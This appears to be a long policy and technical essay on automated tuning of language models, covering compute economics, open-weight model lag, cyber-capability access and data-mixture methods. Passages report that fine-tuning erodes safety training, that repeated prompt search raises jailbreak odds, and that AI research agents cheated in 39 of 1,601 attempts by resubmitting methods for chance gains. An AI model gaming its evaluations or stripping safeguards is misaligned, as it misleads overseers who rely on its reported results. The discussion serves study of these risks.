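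Small developers have also already made much of their modest gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with one modern refinement. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Anyone starting a project now will use a Transformer, so the historical rate is a poor guide to what they will gain next year.

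The study supports the argument that tuning matters less, since a decade of ordinary refinements produced such small gains. But Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with data selection, which automated tuning can also cover. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

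They also acknowledge that better hyperparameters could change their own results. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse than the newer Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings with which it performed almost as well. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, and nobody has tuned them as thoroughly as Transformers, so some of the Transformer's apparent superiority may be due to better tuning.

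### Whether efficiency raises spending on compute

According to the rebound argument, even large tuning gains would make compute more important. This argument became prominent in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. An Epoch AI newsletter argued that demand for chips would rise, although many commentators expected it to fall. Because of the performance effect, better methods make very large training runs more worthwhile. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers buy more of them.

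Whether total spending rises when AI gets cheaper depends on how readily buyers switch to it from other things, such as human labour. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard textbook model, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else is proportional to *p*^(1 − σ), where *p* is the relative price of AI, so AI's share of spending grows as its price falls only if σ is greater than one. If the price halves, for example, the ratio doubles when σ is 2 and falls by about 30% when σ is 0.5.

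The newsletter's main evidence is that investment in AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains didn't prevent spending from growing, but not that they caused the growth. Such growth can stop. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as they got cheaper, then fell back once most buyers had the devices they needed. The newsletter suggests that AI could escape this pattern because it might replace workers. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of US GDP, compared with 0.6% for all computing hardware.

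A strong rebound would help the richest developers stay ahead, but a group that needs only last year's capability would still benefit from better tuning.

### The reply from diminishing returns

Staying ahead may also be worth less and less. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader's budget grows about 3.6-fold every year, and the "meek" developer's never changes. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on compute *C* like this:

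*L* = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. As the leader's model approaches that floor, further spending improves it little, while the meek developer's model keeps improving. The leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss if both get the same progress | Gap in loss if the meek developer's methods improve only 1.3-fold a year |
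|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 0.32 |

After ten years, the leader spends 336,000 times as much and has less than half of its peak advantage. The last column uses a more pessimistic rate of about 1.3-fold a year, based on the 20-fold gain for tiny runs since 2012, even though a $1,000 run is much larger than those. The gap still peaks and then shrinks, but it gets twice as wide and closes much more slowly. Convergence therefore depends heavily on small developers getting a fair share of new methods.

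The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed quickly. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

Whether a cheaper model catches up also depends on what people want from it. A coding model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so a cheaper model eventually catches up on that measure. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no such limit, so the biggest spender can stay ahead on task length even as the gap in success rate closes. For measures without a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues proved that, if growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of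 compute. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Users also differ in how much reliability they need. Under common scaling assumptions, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, which is essential for a user who needs 99.99% reliability but a waste of money for one who is happy with 99%.

When small developers catch up, they rely on shared progress, and Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy would slow that progress. If small developers catch up this way, openly published methods, including tuning methods, would matter more than the argument about compute implies.

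### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who want a capable model will never train one from scratch, so the lag that matters to them is between the best models and the best they can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as well as a given open-weight model. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, that puts releases from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

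The lag depends on the date when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind as time passed. A model's lag is therefore shortest at release. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over several months, using its own index of general capability. It found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in the estimate it published in October 2025.

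Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

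A general score can hide a longer lag in a particular skill. Governments have looked most closely at cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

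AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It's unclear whether a model gets stuck because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. Even so, a lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for models from 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

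| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model's general score on one day | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, averaged over several months | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks, by release date | 4–7 months |
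| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capability on a combined index, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models seem to lag further in cybersecurity than they do in general. The numbers in the table come from different tests, so the change from AISI's July figure to Epoch AI's October one doesn't show that these models are falling further behind in cybersecurity. All five figures probably differ somewhat from the true lag. Companies may have had stronger private models before their public ones, which would make the true lag longer. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer than its tests suggest.

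The measurements also show only how long ago frontier models had the capabilities that open-weight models have now. Nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. AISI makes this point about two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. AISI doesn't treat the recent lag as a forecast of when open-weight models will match these two.

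In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes from the narrow gap that arguing about who should have access to a closed model such as Mythos no longer makes much sense. AISI thinks the gap is still useful because it gives defenders a few months to prepare. Both could be right if restrictions delay access without preventing it.

### What a downloader doesn't have to pay

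At Epoch AI's best guess for the speed of progress, the follower with a hundredth of the leader's training budget needs two years to match a new capability. Someone who waits for an open-weight release needs perhaps three to seven months and almost no training budget.

Released weights spare their users the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that would take about four million H100 hours, which would cost roughly $12 million at $3 an hour, excluding tests, failed runs and salaries. Moonshot has already paid for all of this, and the weights are free to download.

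Someone who trains a model from scratch pays for pretraining, fine-tuning and running it, while someone who downloads the weights pays only for fine-tuning and running it. A tuning method that made pretraining 1.7 times as efficient would save the first person about $5 million on a model like Kimi K2.5, but would save the downloader nothing.

Hardware still limits which models people can run themselves. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, and the best one for a single GPU scores 23 points below. But many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, so users don't need their own hardware. At those prices, AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.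 A hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, so someone with bad intentions may prefer a weaker model on a private machine. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year or less.

Once people have copies of published weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor how they use it or repair its safeguards. Training methods spread too, but someone who has only a method still needs the compute to use it.

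The argument is weakest on where the weights come from. The developers who train open-weight models usually have much less compute than the leaders. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better data, better methods or learning from stronger models' output could all have contributed, and tuning may have too. If it did, a tuning method could give downloaders a better model even if it saves them nothing directly.

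The supply of weights also depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. Mozilla reports that Washington recently considered and rejected a ban. If new releases stopped, people could keep the models they already had, but anyone who wanted a better one would have to train it, so the cost of pretraining would matter again. Even with a steady supply, a downloader who wants something the model can't already do has to pay for *F*, and cheaper tuning reduces that cost directly.

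## The argument that open tuning research does more good than harm

Many people adapt downloaded models for purposes unrelated to weapons or hacking. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, gives two examples in his case for open AI. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the handset. Krikorian says neither group could have rented what it needed.

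The argument for open tuning research is that it helps people like these far more than it helps attackers, and also helps defenders.

### Who gains from cheaper adaptation

Chan and colleagues, who warned about accessible fine-tuning, also listed its benefits. A large developer is unlikely to produce a version of its model for each of hundreds of languages, but volunteers can if fine-tuning is cheap enough. Academics also need fine-tuning for research. One group used it to discover that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. Chan and colleagues also worried about concentrated power, because rich companies and states will adapt models to their own purposes whatever it costs. Cheap methods would let civil society build its own models too, for instance to check facts in the media.

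Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, made a similar case in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). He argues that openness is the foundation of scientific progress, which helps safety, and that no single group can easily earn enough trust to control such a powerful technology. He also lists a commercial motive for supporting open models: big companies profit when the products that complement their own become cheap.

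Cheaper tuning removes only one of the obstacles these users face. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers about open models, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as a challenge, 24% named maintenance, and only 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising. Cheaper tuning also does little to change who supplies the models, so thousands of groups may tune models independently and still depend on a few suppliers. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

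### Checking results and saving energy

Downloadable weights let outsiders test a model, but they also need the training data and code to find out why it works. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release the weights, data and code of its national model.

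Open tuning research lets researchers test new tools against older ones. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues at Cisco compared their new prompt optimiser, described in *FAPO* (2026), with an older one, GEPA, by running GEPA's published code from the same starting prompts. The new optimiser usually scored higher, but GEPA did better on competition mathematics with all three models they tried. Outside researchers could not make this comparison if both tools were secret.

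Tuning searches that use less compute could also save a lot of energy. Morrison (2026) estimates in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that developing the Olmo 3 models took about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, and that experiments, failed runs and other development work accounted for 82.2% of the compute, compared with 37% for SmolLM3. If energy use is proportional to compute, halving Olmo 3's development work would have saved about five gigawatt-hours, though only some of that work was tuning.

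More efficient tuning probably wouldn't reduce developers' total energy use. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the impact of a decade of model training and found that energy use grew exponentially even as hardware became more efficient. This fits the rebound argument, although it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. A university with a fixed budget would probably run more experiments on the same electricity, which would help its research without reducing its emissions.

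### Tuning for defence

Defenders can use a tuner as easily as attackers can. Kassianik and colleagues tested theirs on a routine security analysis task, which was to read the description of a known software vulnerability and name the type of weakness behind it, out of 263 types. The tuner could change only the prompt. On 827 test cases, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points with GPT-5, by 7.1 points (about 59 more correct answers) with a small security model, and by 2.0 points with a version of that small model trained to reason.

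They also tuned a privacy pipeline, in which a model on the user's own machine consults a stronger remote one without passing on personal details. With GPT-4.1-mini, the score for answer quality and privacy rose from 68 to 94. GEPA had already reached 91, so most of the gain was possible without the new method.

Safety can be part of the score. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, used an AI agent to rewrite the code around a model, including its prompts and any step that screens requests. The agent tried to maximise

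*R* = accuracy + safety − token cost,

where using 1,000 fewer tokens was worth one percentage point of accuracy. Half of the safety score came from refusing requests that would be dangerous for a particular user, and half from answering harmless ones, so a system that refused everything would score only 0.5. The finished systems averaged 0.781 on safety, compared with 0.569 for a similar search that considered only accuracy. They were also more accurate on ordinary tasks, at 0.539 against 0.478.

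Some of the improvement came from the safety guidance Mukherjee and Tanjim had given the agent for each kind of task. Without it, the safety score fell to 0.716. TextGrad, an existing prompt optimiser, reached 0.747 with no separate safety objective. With about 150 test cases, the difference between 0.747 and 0.781 could easily be due to chance.

### When the score leaves out safety

Most tuning research measures only how well the model does its task, and the settings that are best for the task can be bad for safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports what happened when researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave highly harmful answers to 0.3% of dangerous test requests. Afterwards the rate depended on two hyperparameters that any tuner would adjust:

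| Batch size | Harmful answers at a learning rate of 0.00002 | Harmful answers at a learning rate of 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher learning rates also generally improved accuracy on the task. A tuner that scores settings only on accuracy would therefore tend to choose the less safe one, and its user would have no reason to notice. The small firms and universities that gain most from automated tuning may also be the least likely to run a separate safety test. Including a safety test in the tuner's score would partly fix this, but the search would take longer.

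### Automated safety training

Some researchers have used automated tuning mainly to make models safer. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an open-source agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). In a larger study published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents ten faults to reduce, one at a time, in a small open-weight model. The faults included deception, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training).

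Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much the training had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score on each. Raising a score from 40 to 91 out of 100, for example, would close 85% of the gap. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

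The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' methods beat the best human proposal on all seven faults the researchers addressed. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans.

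That contest favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The low cost is harder to dispute. An agent uses about $4 of model calls an hour, so a university could afford to run five of them for the full 48 hours, which costs $960 plus about 75 hours of training on one GPU.

Someone who wanted to make a model less safe could also use the public code, by replacing the safety benchmarks with a score for harmful compliance. But people can already strip out safety training cheaply, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2023, so the published code probably helps defenders more, because their job was harder.

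A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to measure some faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, and that agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a model that isn't safe. For this reason, Chen, Wen and Kirchner limited their study to faults with established benchmarks. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in hope of a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating.

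### Project Glasswing and the head start

Defenders can also use the leaders' head start, the adaptation buffer that Toner recommends. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company withheld the model from the public and gave access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

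Glasswing shows how well defenders can use a head start to find flaws, though it isn't a tuning project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws from those scans, and 90.6% were real. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing's first months, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

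Repairs have gone much more slowly. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs reported to them. Anthropic said that it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing bugs, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Those 90 days have since passed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record on 2 November, 15 more fixes than in early September. The record is incomplete, since VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic by its own methods. The record also omits repairs companies make to their own software, where progress seems faster.

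People, many of them volunteers, have to read every report of a flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. He suspects that this is partly because the prompt was generic. If he is right, automatically tuning the prompt to match the maintainers' ratings could help with review, which is the bottleneck.

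Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time, so we can't tell from it whether the head start worked.

A patch protects only those who install it. In November 2026 attackers were exploiting flaws in two telecommunications products even though patches were available, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). Defenders have to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. Prompt search has the same imbalance. A defender wants a prompt that works well on average, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a model can keep going until a single prompt succeeds. If each attempt had a hypothetical 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent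 attempts would succeed is about 63%.

Success with Firefox is weak evidence about pathogens, because biology is probably harder to defend than software. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A stronger model might shorten vaccine design but leave the other steps almost as slow as before.

### Which benefits need full publication

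Local adaptation is the strongest argument for openness. A community that rents a model depends on the provider's terms and the provider's government. In 2026, Anthropic announced that a US export-control directive had suspended all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A group running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working.

Independent checking doesn't require full publication, but it does require more than a company's word. The American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, had private access to early versions of the filters that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks, and found weaknesses that the company could repair before release. The public still has to trust the institutes and Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company was asking for this kind of trust when it withheld details of its findings.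 Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but VulnCheck could question the results only because part of the record was public.

Most of the defensive benefits of a very strong model are available without releasing it. Since August, customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Vetted security professionals can apply for greater access. In a test of 50 simulated cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all of them for ordinary users, 46 for users in the lowest vetted tier, and none for those in the next tier, who may test systems by attacking them.

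The drawback of tiered access is that a company chooses who gets the best defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced tools, and vetting that many will be slow.

Tuning methods are harder to restrict than models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. Using a tuning method requires only a description and some code, which anyone can copy. Keeping tuning research secret would also withhold safety methods from the people who release and adapt open-weight models, many of whom no company has vetted.

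However, people who use the published code may still depend on a company's model to run it. The Cisco optimiser, Mukherjee and Tanjim's system and the August safety study all used Claude to run the search, so Anthropic could refuse to serve someone who was tuning for harm. An open-weight model could replace Claude, perhaps with worse results, and then nobody would be monitoring the search. Researchers could still publish a method with its safety tests but withhold any prompts, data or settings already tuned for a dangerous task, because those would save an attacker from having to run the search.

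## How much automated tuning saves when a model is trained

A published tuning method can help an attacker or defender only as much as it saves them, and that depends on what they already have. For example, a method that coordinates 128 GPUs better helps the owner of a cluster a lot but doesn't help someone with a single chip.

### How the search works

Trying every combination of settings soon becomes impossible, since 14 hyperparameters with three values each give 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Random search instead draws each setting at random from its allowed range. Sixty random trials have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations. Random search also tests more values of each setting. Nine random trials test nine learning rates, compared with three in a three-by-three grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The weakness of random search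 is that it doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

Bayesian optimisation does use them. After each trial, the program fits a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination it hasn't tried. In a common version, it then tries the combination with the highest value of

μ + βσ,

where β controls how much uncertainty counts in a combination's favour. Suppose one combination has a predicted score of 80 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 78 with an uncertainty of 4. If β is 1, the values are 81 and 82, so the program tries the second, which could turn out much better than expected. If β is 0.5, the values are 80.5 and 80, and it plays safe with the first. A variant called TPE sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are more common among the good. Another, SMAC, makes its predictions with a large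 set of decision trees.

An evolution strategy tests a group of candidate settings at a time. CMA-ES, a widely used one, draws combinations of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, moves its centre towards those that scored well, and stretches it in directions that keep producing improvements. If a higher learning rate works well only with a larger batch, the distribution stretches in the direction in which both increase.

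All of these methods need a score for every trial. A short run provides one with little compute, but early scores can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that with a poor data mixture a model can get worse as training continues, so formulas that assume steady improvement don't fit. Their method, JoBS, uses a network to predict final scores from the settings and the scores after 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps.

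That network learns from full runs, each of which takes as many steps as ten short ones. In a budget of 50,000 steps, ten full runs leave room for 400 short trials but give poor predictions, while 45 give better predictions but leave room for only 50 short trials. Chen and colleagues calculated that the best number of full runs is between about 25 and 35, and used 30.

Settings from a small model don't always carry over to a large one, because the best values change with size. In the records that Guo and colleagues collected, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters but 0.00069 for one with 429 million. Training on more text raised the best rate slightly. So a developer has to extrapolate from the trend across test runs, and the result becomes less certain the further it extends beyond them.

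### Choosing the data mixture

The proportions in a training mixture must add up to one, so more code means less of something else. Newer work on choosing these proportions usually starts from DoReMi (2023) and RegMix (2024). Both methods use experiments on small stand-ins, called proxy models, before the main training run.

DoReMi trains one small proxy model and adjusts the mixture of training text during training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, classes it as a minimax method because training lowers the proxy's loss while the mixture shifts towards the kinds of text where the loss is relatively high. The developer then trains the full-sized model on the resulting proportions. The method tends to produce a balanced mixture that suits no single task especially well.

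RegMix chooses a mixture of training text by predicting how well a model trained on it will do. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), the RegMix team trained 512 models, with one million parameters each, on a billion tokens apiece, using random mixtures of 17 kinds of text. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's result from the proportions in its mixture, and used it to pick a mixture for a larger model. The small models' scores don't have to match the larger model's, as long as the mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes.

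Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, replaced the 512 proxies with one. They relied on the fact that showing a model twice as much code has the same average effect as showing it the same amount and counting its errors on code twice. Each proportion αᵢ then becomes an ordinary number in the training formula, and the program can calculate how changing it would affect the loss on a separate validation text:

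∂L_val / ∂αᵢ = −η (∇L_val · ∇Lᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two gradients measure how the validation loss and the loss on source *i* change with the model's weights. If the gradients point the same way, training on source *i* lowers the validation loss, so the program raises that source's share. It lowers the share if they point in opposite directions.

The search took 1.3 GPU-hours. Tan and colleagues report that this is up to 550 times faster than RegMix and 55 times faster than CLIMB, a 2025 method. Most of the reduction comes from training one tiny proxy model instead of 512, as RegMix does, or 64, as CLIMB does. They then used the mixture to train a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. That model got the best average score across 14 tests and came first on nine of them.

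How much money a 550-fold saving is worth depends on whether one counts FLOP or GPU-hours. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the final run took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. RegMix's 512 proxies took only about 3 × 10¹⁸, or 2% of that, leaving out the parameters that store the vocabulary, so there was almost nothing to save. In GPU-hours, however, the proxies took 550 times 1.3, or 715, which is about seven times what the final run would need on an H100 at a typical speed. The two measures differ because a tiny model leaves most of a GPU idle.

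Automated tuning cuts the search for good training settings from a month to an afternoon for someone with one GPU. The saving would matter much less to a company with thousands of GPUs, because either search would use little of its computing capacity.

*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) points out that tiny proxy models are also less reliable when the target includes harder skills such as mathematics and code, because they don't train for long enough. Many developers therefore use mid-sized proxies, which are too expensive for many research institutes. Newer methods partly reduce this cost. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used the whole course of each proxy's training to plan a mixture that changes over time, and beat RegMix with 128 proxies instead of 512. But that test also used a one-billion-parameter model, so it's weak evidence about models large enough to be dangerous.

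### The limit on what a cheaper search can save

Let the final training run cost 1 and the search for its settings cost *s*, so that a search with *s* = 0.5 costs half as much as the run. If automation makes the search *k* times cheaper and the final run stays the same, the total falls from 1 + *s* to 1 + *s*/*k*. The fraction saved is

*s* / (1 + *s*) × (1 − 1/*k*).

Even reducing the search to zero can't save more than *s* / (1 + *s*) of the total. With *k* = 4, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.125 when *s* = 0.5, a saving of 25%, and from 51 to 13.5 when *s* = 50, a saving of about 74%.

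| Project | Search cost, *s* | Saved if the search is 4 times cheaper | Saved if the search is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative pretraining run | 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| SmolLM3, counting all tests and debugging as search | 0.58 | 28% | 37% |
| Olmo 3, counting all development work as search | 4.6 | 62% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 98% |

The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 figures are too generous, because only some of the development work was tuning.

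Fine-tuning gains more from automated tuning than pretraining does because the final run is short. A developer can repeat it fifty times in search of good settings, which nobody would do with a run that takes months. Each new task also needs its own search, so someone who fine-tunes ten models searches ten times. A developer who pretrains one large model searches once, mostly on small versions.

In dollars, though, pretraining saves far more than fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues needed about a second per training step on one H200, so at $3 an hour their 1,000-step final fine-tuning run would cost less than a dollar and a 50,000-step search about $42. Cutting the search cost to a quarter would save about $31. The same reduction would save $4.5 million on a pretraining project if its main run cost $12 million, roughly the estimate for Kimi K2.5, and its search cost half as much. Saving $31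 per model might matter to a company that fine-tunes hundreds of them, but an extra $31 is unlikely to stop someone from fine-tuning one.

If better settings also let the final run reach the same result with 1/*g* of the computing, the total becomes 1/*g* + *s*/*k*, and the ceiling no longer applies. A *g* of 1.7 cuts the computing needed for the final run by 41%, however little the search used.

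### Better fine-tuning on one GPU

Running all of JoBS's 30 full and 200 short trials at full length would take 230,000 steps instead of 50,000. So *k* is at most 4.6, and lower in practice because a predicted score is less reliable than a measured one.

Chen and colleagues used the extra trials to get a better model from the same search budget. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and compared JoBS with combinations of existing methods, some for choosing the data and others for choosing the fine-tuning settings. The model tuned with JoBS scored 86.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 75.2% for the best of the other combinations.

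That comparison was uneven because JoBS received the GSM8K score after each full trial, while the rivals had no feedback from the test and had to target an even mixture of subjects. The pool of training data also included GSM8K's practice questions, though not the test questions. JoBS chose a mixture with 34% GSM8K questions and left out four of the nine datasets, while DoReMi used all nine, with only 11% from GSM8K. Much of the 10.8-point gap may therefore come from JoBS's access to GSM8K scores during tuning.

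On five other tests, the rivals included combinations that used ordinary Bayesian optimisation and did get feedback:

| Test | Best rival combination | JoBS |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 64.3 | 74.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 74.7 | 72.1 |

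JoBS leads by a lot on two tests and by a little on two others, but trails on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues report somewhat different JoBS scores elsewhere in the paper, such as 69.5 on MMLU and 76.2 on TriviaQA, so gaps of a few points don't mean much. In tests on larger models, a version of JoBS that adjusts all the weights in the chosen layers beat the better of two rivals by five points at eight billion parameters and by two at both 14 and 32 billion.

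A single person can still use this gain. The whole search takes about 13 hours on one H200, the code is public, and the resulting specialised model is noticeably better. JoBS continued to beat the other forms of Bayesian optimisation when Chen and colleagues removed GSM8K's practice questions from the pool, so users need related training data, but not in exactly the form of the test. They also need a test that measures what they want.

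### Free optimisers against AI agents

Someone with one GPU can tune a model well with existing methods. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch, a project in which Karpathy had an AI agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model (about 50 million parameters). Four of the methods were long-established and free, four used a language model to choose what to try, and one combined the two approaches.

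Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200 GPU, split into five-minute trials, and the researchers ran each method three times. Most methods searched the same 14 hyperparameters, but one version of the agent could rewrite the training code freely. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, and the starting settings scored about 0.991.

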